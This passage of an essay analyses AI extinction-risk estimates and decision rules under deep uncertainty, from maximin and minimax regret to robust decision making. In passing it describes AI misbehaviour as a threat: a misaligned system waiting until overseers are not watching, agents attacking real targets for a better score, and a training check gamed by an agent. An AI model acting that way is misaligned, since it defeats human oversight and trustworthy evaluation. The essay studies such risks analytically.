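The choice of precedent accounts for much of that range. If advanced AI is like a newly intelligent species, the relevant figures include the share of large animals that died out after people arrived, and the weighted average is 6.7%. If it is like other threats that people have said could end humanity, such as asteroids and engineered plagues, the average is about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. The type of average also matters, since a geometric mean, which is less influenced by a few large values, lowers the first figure from 6.7%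 to 0.5%.

A third comparison is with earlier inventions that seemed threatening, none of which has killed everyone. Under Freitas-Groff's starting assumption, after *n* such inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1). That is about 6% after seven inventions and about 0.6% after 81, so the estimate depends heavily on which inventions one counts as threatening.

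Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side cites the precedent it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that some precedents are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which precedents a high or low estimate depends on. That is fair, since someone who puts extinction at 0.005% should be able to say why AI is more like an asteroid than like the arrival of human beings.

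Skilled forecasters can also estimate the overall probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated the century's dangers with "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events unusually well. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median specialist put it at 3%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. Participants often cited the difficulty of killing everyone, which is consistent with the lower estimates for extinction.

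Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the forecasters underestimated the progress that followed. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust their view of how fast AI would improve, but a weaker reason to distrust their view of extinction, since a person can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right that remote islands are hard to reach. The estimates Axios collected in 2026 are mostly far higher, but they come from prominent individuals who didn't all mean the same thing by "doom".

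### Whether the numbers are good enough to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all such figures. They accept that concrete evidence of the danger might come too late, but note that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to the risk of alien invasion, for example. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have physical laws and a record of past impacts. Nobody has either for AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the probabilities speculation that seems more credible because it is expressed in numbers.

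A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that her estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Suppose she gives 1% to events whose real chance is 0.1%. Over 100 independent events, there is about a 90% chance that none will happen. If 1% were correct, there would still be a 37% chance that none would happen. A hundred comparable events would therefore often fail to reveal her tenfold error, and there have been no comparable events for human extinction.

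These objections rule out treating 5.1% as a measurement, but they don't justify acting as though the risk were zero. In a comment on the essay, Englander points out that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make matters worse. A government that does nothing is still relying on a judgement about the risk, and that judgement is harder to criticise if nobody has written it down.

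The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that many decisions depend only on whether the risk is above or below some level, not on a precise figure. Suppose a safety test is justified if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and a ban is justified only above 20%. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is too wide to settle whether to impose the ban, but every figure in it justifies the test. Splitting the risk into steps is useful even if the total isn't, because it shows what evidence would narrow the range. For Carlsmith and Soares, that would be evidence about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power.

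This reply needs a defensible minimum probability, and sounding modest is not enough to justify one. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would call for urgent research and precautions. Few people would dispute that, but a sceptic can fairly ask where the 1% comes from. Freitas-Groff's lowest starting probability for extinction by 2070 is 0.01%, while his lowest for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control is 5%. A 1% minimum is therefore easier to defend for loss of control than for extinction.

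## Choosing which worst cases to plan for

A planner who distrusts every probability estimate in this debate can compare the worst outcomes of the available options instead. The best-known rule of this kind, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But any such rule needs a list of the outcomes that count as possible, and what is on the list can determine which option the rule picks.

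Suppose a government has to license a powerful AI model or ban it. Licensing it might end in a takeover that kills everyone. A ban might drive the work into a secret military laboratory, whose system then kills everyone. If every possibility anyone suggests counts, the worst outcome of licensing, banning or delaying is extinction, so a worst-case rule can't choose between them. If the takeover counts but the secret laboratory doesn't, the rule favours a ban. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, credits the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson with the point that drawing the line between possible and impossible matters as much as choosing the rule.

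According to the philosopher Hopster, writers on precaution disagree about a great deal but seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to warrant precaution. It is hard to say which threats are realistic.

### Hansson's two tests

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) examines mere-possibility arguments about nanotechnology. The negative version is an argument against an action because it can lead to a bad outcome, and the positive version is an argument for an action because it can lead to a good one.

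Such arguments are sometimes sound. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody warns him that it could be loaded. He has no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. The argument is sound partly because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and doing so carries no comparable danger.

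Most decisions are less one-sided. Almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war, and doing nothing might too, so there is no limit to the arguments one can make from mere possibility. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities someone happens to have mentioned, or picking those that suit one's own view. He proposes two tests.

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and at least as important. For example, critics of nanotechnology feared that armies would use insect-sized flying robots to attack people. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. If the opposite effect is only equally important, the two arguments cancel out, and neither supports a decision.

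The test of alternative causes is to ask whether something just as bad is equally plausible without the action. Some people opposed nanotechnology because it might widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson answers that any useful new technology might do that, including whatever people would fund instead.

Scientific evidence can justify setting other cases aside. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson recalls the 1969 scare over "polywater", a supposed form of water that would turn all the ordinary water on Earth into more of itself and destroy all life. Some people proposed precautions, but its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. He also discusses the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Studies found no difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has offered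 a plausible mechanism. The bare possibility that the vaccine causes autism is no stronger than the possibility that it *protects* against autism.

Betz calls arguments from this kind of symmetry weak and preliminary because a more careful analysis will replace them, so they work best as a first filter.

### Killing everyone and saving everyone

"AI might kill everyone, so nobody should build it" is a negative mere-possibility argument. Its opposite is "AI might prevent extinction, so somebody should build it". The two arguments cancel out because both concern the survival of the species and, as bare possibilities, neither is more plausible than the other.

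The dangerous and safe possibilities don't stay balanced once people explain how they could come about. On the dangerous side, there are reasons for a system to seek power, a list of what it would need to exterminate humanity, and cases of AI agents attacking real targets to get a better score. Nobody has shown that these add up to a workable route to extinction, but they make the danger much more than a bare possibility.

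Most of the extinction risk that AI could remove probably comes from human inventions such as engineered pathogens, which AI might also make easier to produce. Natural disasters probably account for little of it, because our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. If nature had a 0.1% chance of wiping us out in each century, we would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long. As in the collider case, though, past survival is weaker evidence than it looks.

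The two mechanisms may not involve the same kind of AI. Designing vaccines and tracking asteroids take capable tools, but not obviously a system that can outwit everyone and preserve itself. A ban on the most powerful autonomous systems might therefore leave much of the protection in place. A serious objection is that only a superintelligent system could stop another one built by somebody reckless, but anyone who raises it has to explain why the defending system would be safer than the one it was meant to stop.

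Timing matters too. Suppose AI would remove a 1% risk of extinction per century from other causes. Building it ten years later would then add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk. If researchers used those ten years to cut the risk from AI itself from 3% to 2%, the delay would do about ten times as much good as harm. If they made no progress on that risk, the delay would only do harm. These figures are invented, and people would have to estimate the real ones to decide which argument is stronger.

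### Shown to be possible, or merely not refuted

In *What's the worst case?* (2010), Betz asks how anyone can justify a claim about the worst that could happen when reliable probabilities aren't available. He defines a possibility as something consistent with our relevant background knowledge, a definition Curry quotes in *Worst case scenarios versus fat tails* (2014). Betz separates two kinds of possibility that people usually treat as one. A possibility is *verified* if someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know, and *unverified* if someone has described it but nobody has shown whether it is consistent.

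"Verified" doesn't mean true, or even likely. A fair coin landing heads a hundred times in a row is a verified possibility.

Betz uses the distinction to resolve a dilemma he had set out in *Varieties of Possibility* (2009). Planners who consider only what somebody has shown to be possible ("modal inductivism") will ignore some dangers until it is too late, while those who consider everything that nobody has refuted ("modal falsificationism") will face more possibilities than they can handle. Betz recommends reporting the different kinds of possibility separately. In practice, this means an assessor should name both the worst outcome that somebody has shown to be possible and the worst that nobody has refuted.

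Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* describes a study that took 0.52 to 0.98 metres as the fully possible range of sea level rise by 2100 if emissions were high. The researchers also found estimates of 1.5, 2 and 5 metres for the maximum rise, with more disagreement about the higher ones. A town could build its sea wall for one metre and leave room to raise it, without treating a five-metre rise as either established or ruled out.

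AI agents have broken into a real company, so that is a verified possibility. Extinction through a combination of pathogens is unverified, because RAND's team could neither establish that it was possible nor rule it out. Listing both simply as "possible" makes the extinction scenario look better supported than it is, but leaving it out treats it as if it had been ruled out.

Curry (2019) suggests checking a scenario by testing each link in the story and then testing the outcome against physical limits. This is sensible, but the links must also be possible *together*. Either of two runners can win a race outright, but they can't both do so. Similarly, a story about AI might require people to watch a system too closely for it ever to practise an attack, but also require the system to attack later with skill it could only have gained through practice.

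Katzav thinks "not refuted" is too weak a standard for practical decisions, because a claim can meet it merely through ignorance. For example, a six-year-old may know nothing that rules out the child next door having hacked an offline computer game while the machine was switched off. But Katzav finds Betz's standard for verified possibilities too strict, because nobody can check a climate forecast against everything relevant that people know. He proposes taking a possibility seriously if nobody knows it to be false and it fits knowledge that at least roughly captures the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms at work.

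This is a good standard for pathogens, because scientists know roughly how diseases spread. It works less well for the goals of systems more capable than any yet built, because nobody has even a rough theory of those goals. Applied strictly, it would exclude takeover because of our ignorance, however dangerous the systems were. But Katzav leaves room for a middle category of possibilities that researchers should take seriously but planners shouldn't yet act on.

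Not everyone accepts the possibilistic approach, even for climate models. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, argues that the approach can't correct for known biases and that scientists should interpret the models probabilistically in at least some cases.

No list will be complete, either. Betz points out that planners can be surprised by something nobody had thought of, or by the discovery that some of their background knowledge was wrong. The first factory owners could not have put the greenhouse effect on a list of worst cases, because nobody yet knew about it.

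### Clarke and Schneier

The sociologist Lee Clarke defends thinking about worst cases. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he complains that people equate reason with thinking about probabilities, and so dismiss worry about unlikely events as irrational. In *Possibilistic thinking* (2008), he adds that large disasters don't provide a regular enough record for anyone to work out a normal distribution. He wants planners to pay more attention to consequences while still considering how likely an event is.

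The security expert Bruce Schneier takes nearly the opposite view. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he describes worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, which "substitutes imagination for thinking". He complains that people who reason this way count the possible harm of an action but not the benefits, demand proof that the nightmare is impossible, and focus on what people don't know. Worst-case thinking can also support either side of any question. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but without it the country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy.

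Schneier rightly criticizes people who treat a worst case as a forecast, but Clarke doesn't recommend doing that. His complaint that worst cases support both sides is close to Hansson's test of alternative effects. Schneier concludes that the whole method is a "cheap trick", whereas Hansson uses the same observation to sort good arguments from bad ones. Hansson's response is more useful here because planners can't go back to probabilities when nobody has reliable ones.

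Schneier also says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. He means this as a defence against scaremongers, but with AI it applies both to a ban and to the release of a system more capable than any before it, since each would be a change.

### The reasonable worst case

The British government's National Risk Register, a guide to what emergency planners should prepare for, gives a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. This is the worst plausible version of an event after officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. In the 2023 edition's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die.

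A single concrete scenario lets hospitals and councils work out how many beds and staff they would need. But the officials who choose it may discount too many possibilities. In the 2017 edition of the National Risk Register, the government said that a new infectious disease, as distinct from pandemic flu, might kill up to 100 people in Britain, but Covid-19 killed more than 200,000. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single scenarios and assess a wider range.

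The 2023 and 2025 editions contain no scenario for an AI catastrophe. The government treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, one that does continuing damage rather than causing a sudden emergency, and analyzes such risks separately. This approach suits accumulative AI risk better than a sudden takeover. Which worst cases belong on a list depends on the decision the list is for. An emergency plan can sensibly leave out extinction, because nobody would be left to carry it out, but that does not mean governments can ignore extinction when deciding which systems companies may build.

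Officials also need a way to decide what is "highly unlikely". Curry proposes counting the extreme assumptions in a scenario. Her "plausible" worst case uses at most one borderline impossible assumption. A "possible" worst case uses several but withstands attempts to refute it, while a "conceivable" one sets everything to its most extreme value and is refuted. But Curry warns that counting alone can mislead, because some assumptions barely affect the outcome and others interact. In an AI scenario, a careless company, a rushed safety test and a slow regulator may all result from the same race between companies, so they should hardly count as three separate assumptions.

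### When an adversary picks the input

Computer scientists often judge a program by the input that makes it perform worst. Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, picks one item, separates the rest into smaller and larger ones, and repeats the process on each group. For a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons on average. But if it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, it makes about 500 billion.

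A sorting program's average running time is good enough for someone whose lists arrive in no particular order, but not for the owner of a website that sorts whatever strangers send, because an attacker can send the worst list every time. One remedy is to have the program pick items at random, so that the attacker can't tell in advance which list will be bad.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets a model to give dangerous instructions, and ordinary users send a million prompts a day. Ordinary use will then cause the failure about once every ten days. But an attacker who finds the prompt can use it at any time and share it with others.

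It makes sense to assume an adversary when something is searching for failures and a single failure could do serious harm. The searcher may be a criminal, or a misaligned system that understands its overseers and can wait until they aren't looking. Training can also find failures without any hostile intent, as when the agent put a bucket over its head, a behaviour its trainers' check missed.

The assumption exaggerates the danger when nothing is searching for the worst outcome. A model that misreads an instruction hasn't chosen the most damaging mistake available, so the rate of such mistakes is a better guide to the harm. The assumption also exaggerates the danger if the analyst lets the adversary do anything. In the sorting example, the attacker can choose any list but can't rewrite the program or slow down the computer. An analyst who answers every obstacle with "a superintelligence would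 find a way round it" has removed the limits that make this method informative. She should state what the system can do, what it can reach and whether its copies can cooperate, and then look for the worst it could do within those limits.

Schneier has long encouraged people to think like attackers. *The security mindset* (Schneier, 2008) describes how security professionals look for the ways a system can fail. This is consistent with his later criticism of worst-case thinking, because finding the weak point in a particular lock involves analysing that lock, while anyone can imagine a burglar whom no lock could stop without analysing anything.

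### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

Some AI companies take precautions before they know whether a model is dangerous. They define levels of dangerous ability in advance, test each new model, and apply the safeguards for a level if they can't rule out that the model has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it did rule out the need for the next level of protections.

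OpenAI's highest level for hacking, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September, as *Path to Astra* explains.

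This resembles a mere-possibility argument, but it is much more constrained. The list of dangers is short, the company wrote it before testing the model, and test results can remove a danger from it. The rule also concerns what a model can do, so saying that the Critical level can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than predicting a disaster.

Its main weakness is that "rule out" has no fixed meaning. As with RAND's search for a route to extinction, finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. A company keen to release its model could run weak tests and say it had ruled out a danger. To prevent this, the company should state in advance how much remaining risk it would accept, and publish an estimate of how often its tests would miss a dangerous ability.

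### Admitting, holding or dropping a case

These ideas suggest a procedure for deciding what to do with a proposed worst case:

1. Write it as a chain of events that begins with the decision at issue.
2. Look for an equally plausible opposite effect, and ask whether the outcome is just as plausible without the decision. If either test defeats the case, drop it from this decision.
3. Check the links, separately and together, against what people know. Drop the case if it contradicts something well established.
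4. Admit the case if every link fits at least a rough understanding of how things work. If some link is neither supported nor refuted, hold the case.
5. For a held case, name the evidence that would settle it, who will look for it and by when.

Holding a case means funding research and perhaps cheap precautions, without yet building the whole plan around it. Hansson's criteria for serious uncertainties help decide which held cases to investigate first: whether the danger is new, whether its effects would have no limits in space or time, and whether it would disturb a complex system now in balance.

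Suppose a company is deciding whether to let anyone download a model with strong knowledge of biology. Somebody objects that terrorists could use the model to kill everyone with a pathogen.

The opposite effect is that the model might help researchers develop vaccines. But the company could give those researchers access without publishing the model, so this doesn't cancel the objection. Another cause would be an equally capable model that people can already download. The terrorists could use that one instead, so the objection would have little bearing on the company's decision, though it would still matter to a government deciding whether to stockpile masks. This example assumes that no such model exists.

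The objection then turns out to contain several cases:

| Case | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use the model to make a virus, and millions die. | Admit | A few novices have completed the core laboratory tasks in a trial, and past pandemics have killed millions. |
| They use it to make several pathogens, and everyone dies. | Hold | Nobody has shown whether the attack could reach isolated communities, or that it couldn't. |
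| A virus infects every isolated community at once, with nothing to carry it there. | Drop | This contradicts what biologists know about how diseases spread. |

The company can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, so it should investigate the held case before publication. If it could withdraw the model at any time, it would have less reason to wait.

It should also write down what would make it drop a case that it has admitted or held, because precautions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Hansson gives the example of blood donation. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from giving blood for life, to keep HIV out of the supply. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when he wrote in 2020.

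## Decision rules when probabilities are unknown

A government that has decided which worst cases to plan for still has to choose a policy. The table below reduces that choice to three options and two cases, in which the powerful AI systems that companies are about to build are either dangerous or harmless. The payoffs are invented, and 0 stands for life as it is now.

| Option | AI is dangerous | AI is harmless |
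|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | 100 |
| Go slowly | −100 | 60 |
| Halt | −20 | −20 |

Going slowly delays the benefits of harmless AI, but it gives people time to catch most of the danger. Halting leads to a loss of 20 whether or not the systems would have been safe, because people give up the benefits either way.

If the government knew the chance of danger, *p*, it could work out each option's expected value by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results:

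- Proceed: −1,000*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Go slowly: −100*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 160*p*
- Halt: −20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = −20

Proceeding is better than going slowly if 100 − 1,100*p* > 60 − 160*p*, or *p* < 40/940 (about 4.3%). Going slowly is better than halting if 60 − 160*p* > −20, or *p* < 50%. The government should therefore proceed if the chance of danger is below about 4.3%, go slowly if it is between 4.3% and 50%, and halt if it is higher.

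This requires only knowing which of the three bands *p* is in, not its exact value. But AI experts disagree so widely that their estimates fall in all three.

### Maximin, Rawls and Harsanyi

Maximin needs no probabilities. The worst payoff is −1,000 for proceeding, −100 for going slowly and −20 for halting. The least bad of these is −20, so maximin picks halting.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic institutions of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, or what talents they would have. He argued that they would choose the institutions under which the worst-off person does best. Rawls didn't recommend maximin for every decision. He thought it made sense under three conditions:

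- The people choosing have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
- They care little about anything they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
- The options they reject could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

(The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions.)

If −1,000 stands for extinction, proceeding easily meets the third condition. But maximin also rejects going slowly, and people might accept a loss of 100. The second condition requires that people care little about the difference between −20 and 60, but a patient hoping for a new cancer drug would care a lot. The first condition fails if the evidence supports even a rough range for *p*. Halting must also guarantee −20, which it wouldn't do if it drove the work into secret laboratories.

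The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin led to absurd decisions. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of going is death, which is worse than a poor job, so maximin requires her to stay, however safe the flight is and however much she wants the better job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

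In the table, too, halting would be the maximin choice even if harmless AI were worth a million instead of 100 and scientists showed that the chance of danger was one in a billion.

Rawls could reply that the New Yorker doesn't meet his conditions, because airlines have accident records and she cares a great deal about the better job. Harsanyi accepts that following maximin is sometimes reasonable, but he claims this is true only where maximising expected value would give nearly the same results. That claim is hard to test without probabilities, so their real disagreement is about what to do when there are none.

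Harsanyi's own theory relies on treating the cases as equally likely, which Peres (2021) calls Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. With *p* at 50%, proceeding has an expected value of −450, while going slowly and halting tie at −20. But if somebody divides "harmless" into "harmless and popular" and "harmless and unpopular", with the same payoffs, the chance of danger falls to a third and going slowly has the highest expected value, about 7. If somebody instead divides "dangerous" into danger from misaligned systems and danger from terrorists, the chance of danger rises to two-thirds, going slowly falls to about −47, and halting is best. Treating cases as equally likely is therefore less neutral than it sounds, because the best option can depend on how somebody divides the cases, even when nothing about AI has changed.

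Peres defends maximin on practical grounds. It is so simple to calculate that people with different views can converge on it, and social norms require anyone who decides for others to be prudent. The second reason seems to apply especially well to governments. But the people who would have benefited from AI are also "others", and a prudent trustee would consider their losses.

### Minimax regret

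The regret of an option is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in the same case. The best payoff is −20 if AI is dangerous, from halting, and 100 if AI is harmless, from proceeding.

| Option | Regret if dangerous | Regret if harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −20 − (−1,000) = 980 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 980 |
| Go slowly | −20 − (−100) = 80 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 80 |
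| Halt | −20 − (−20) = 0 | 100 − (−20) = 120 | 120 |

Going slowly has the smallest maximum regret, 80, so it is the choice under minimax regret. Unlike maximin, this rule includes what people would give up by halting.

Economists who study climate policy use minimax regret because they can't agree which combined model of the economy and the climate is right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of their methods, describes maximin's decisions as often too conservative. For minimax regret, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) suggests asking "what happens if we are wrong?" and "how much better could we have done?"

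The rule has an awkward feature, which is that adding an option can change the choice between two others. Suppose an adviser proposes a crash programme of defences that costs 200. It would bring benefits worth 250 if AI is dangerous and none if it is harmless, so its payoffs are 50 and −200. The best payoff in the dangerous case rises from −20 to 50, which adds 70 to the regret of every other option in that case:

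| Option | Regret if dangerous | Regret if harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Go slowly | 150 | 40 | 150 |
| Halt | 70 | 120 | 120 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Adding the crash programme to the list changes the minimax regret choice from going slowly to halting, even though the crash programme itself isn't chosen. Maximin and expected value don't have this problem, because they score each option on its own payoffs.

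If the government isn't going to run the programme, it is hard to see why it should matter to the choice between the other two options, although a defender can say that it is informative because it shows how much better people could do in the dangerous case. This feature also lets whoever drafts the list steer the result. Officials who use the rule should list only options they could carry out, then remove each rejected option in turn to see whether the choice changes.

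The climate study also uses probabilities where they exist. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model and uses regret only for the disagreement between models. A government could treat two schools of AI experts similarly. Suppose the optimists put the chance of danger at 2% and the pessimists at 60%. The expected values are 78 for proceeding, 56.8 for going slowly and −20 for halting on the optimists' figure, and −560, −36 and −20 on the pessimists'. The largest regrets are then 540 for proceeding, 21.2 for going slowly and 98 for halting. Going slowly is within 21.2 of the best option whichever school is correct, so the government can choose it without deciding between them.

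### Weighing the best against the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951. The decision-maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for each option's best payoff, and gives the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its worst:

- Proceed: 100α − 1,000(1 − α) = 1,100α − 1,000
- Go slowly: 60α − 100(1 − α) = 160α − 100
- Halt: −20

With α at 0, the rule is the same as maximin. Halting scores highest until α reaches 0.5, and going slowly scores highest from there to about 0.957 (900/940). Proceeding scores highest only above that, so a government would have to be very optimistic to proceed.

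These are the same as the expected-value thresholds, with 1 − α in place of *p*. They match because this table has only two cases, and the dangerous one is worse for both options whose payoffs vary. But *p* describes the world, so evidence can show that a decision-maker's *p* is wrong. Her α describes her attitude, and it's hard to say what could show that to be wrong.

With more than two cases, Hurwicz's rule ignores every payoff between the best and the worst. Suppose we add a third case, in which AI turns out to be moderately harmful, and compare two ways of going slowly. The first has payoffs of −100, 50 and 60 in the dangerous, moderate and harmless cases, and the second has payoffs of −100, −90 and 61. The rule ranks the second higher for any α above 0, because its best payoff is higher by 1 and its worst is the same, but hardly anybody would agree with that ranking. *Tough enough?*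 (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) makes a similar objection to a version of the rule that weighs the highest and lowest expected values across a range of probabilities.

### The least favourable probability

People often know something about a probability but not enough to give a single figure. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) developed a decision rule for such cases in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, starting from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg.

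One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown mixture. A player wins $100 if she correctly names the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would much rather bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn explains this preference. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think black has less than a 50% chance in the second, and by the same reasoning must think red does too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

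In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the player has a set of probabilities in mind and judges each bet by the lowest expected value that any of them gives. If she thinks the second urn might hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either colour is worth only $30 to her, against $50 for the first urn. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as though she followed this rule. One condition is a liking for hedges, such as tossing a coin to decide which colour to name, which gives the player a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the urn.

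Suppose the government admits any chance of danger from 1% to 10%.

| Option | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 − 11 = 89 | 100 − 110 = −10 | −10 |
| Go slowly | 60 − 1.6 = 58.4 | 60 − 16 = 44 | 44 |
| Halt | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the government would go slowly, whereas under maximin it would halt. Maximin evaluates each option as though its worst case were certain, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the least favourable probability within the government's range. Halting ranks last under their rule because even proceeding has a higher expected value, −10, at that probability. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, each option's lowest expected value would be its worst payoff, and the rule would be the same as maximin.

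In this table, only the top of the range matters. A range of 9% to 10% gives the same choice as 1% to 10%. The rule leads to proceeding if the top is below 4.3% and to halting if it is above 50%. One pessimist could therefore halt the whole industry by persuading the government to extend the range to 51%, even if everyone else thought 10% was the limit. Mogensen and Thorstad object to the rule because it gives extreme probabilities too much influence. The government can reduce the problem by requiring evidence for the ends of the range, much as it would for a worst case.

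*Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts this rule with a stricter standard, on which one option beats another only if its expected value is at least as high under every probability under consideration. Going slowly beats halting at every probability from 1% to 10%, so the government can rule out halting without adopting any special attitude to uncertainty. The standard doesn't rank the other two options, because proceeding is better at 1% and going slowly is better at 10%. It is a good first step because it settles part of the question on grounds few people would dispute.

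### Robust decision making

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, who defined deep uncertainty, also developed robust decision making, a way of analysing policies under it. Analysts start with the policies people are considering and look for the futures in which each one fails, instead of first agreeing on a forecast.

The main reason for doing this is that the best policy for a best guess may be terrible if the guess is a little wrong. If the government's best guess for *p* is 3%, proceeding is better than going slowly by 11.8 (67 against 55.2). If the true figure is 10%, proceeding is worse by 54. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, advises doing your best with the probabilities and maximising expected value anyway. That works well when the guess is good or a mistake does little harm, but here a fairly small mistake would lose much more than the right guess would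 gain.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should subsidise energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon.

1. They built a computer model in which many different people and firms decide how much energy to use, and these decisions affect the economy and the climate.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
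3. They limited each uncertain number to a plausible range. Some numbers were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industry. For others, such as how far costlier energy slows growth, they had only a range.
4. There were too many combinations of these numbers to test, so a search program picked out 1,611 to represent the rest.
5. They found the five numbers that mattered most to the choice and varied those, keeping the others at their averages. In each resulting future they measured each policy's regret.
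6. They looked for the conditions that separated the futures in which a policy did well from those in which it did badly.
7. The last step is to search the full set of combinations for counterexamples. If the analysts find any, they can design a new policy or revise the set of futures, and run the analysis again.

They found that using both policies could work better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and if the new technology either got cheaper as more people used it or had to be tried before people could judge it. This finding is more useful to a government than a single ranking because officials can check whether those conditions hold.

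The last step often matters most. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood defences, where a first round of analysis might suggest arrangements of walls that nobody had considered. Analysts also design policies that change with events, by specifying in advance what to watch for and how to respond.

To apply the method to AI, analysts might begin by simulating 1,000 futures. Suppose a policy of developing AI slowly does acceptably in 800 of them, and in 180 of the 200 failures a foreign competitor ignores the slowdown and builds the dangerous system first. The analysts have found the policy's main weakness, and can add a proposal for an international agreement and a plan in case the competitor doesn't sign. They would have learned much less if the 200 failures had nothing in common.

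A robustness score depends on how densely the analysts sample each part of the range of possible futures, so the 800 successes don't mean that the policy has an 80% chance of working. If the analysts added 400 more futures with an uncooperative competitor, the share of successes would fall to about 57%, but the world would be no more dangerous. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that judging policies by such a score brings back the probabilities that people were supposed to lack, though they think there may be an answer.

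### Good enough in most futures

People who use robust decision making often recommend *robust satisficing*. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes this as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that produces such an outcome in the widest set of circumstances.

The choice depends on where one sets the standard. If a payoff of at least −50 is good enough, halting is the only option that qualifies in both cases. If the payoff must be at least 0, halting never qualifies, and the other two options qualify only if AI is harmless. Lempert and his colleagues usually set the standard in terms of regret. If a regret of up to 100 is acceptable, going slowly qualifies in both cases, with regrets of 80 and 40, while proceeding and halting each qualify in only one. Lempert and his colleagues want regret to be small, but Mogensen and Thorstad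 find no account of how small it has to be.

A government that wants robustness could also try to do the *best* in as many circumstances as possible. Under the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, it would pick the option with the highest expected value over the largest share of possible probabilities. In the table, halting is best over 50% of the range from 0% to 100%, going slowly over 45.7% and proceeding over 4.3%, so halting narrowly wins. But the rule doesn't account for how badly an option does where it isn't the best.

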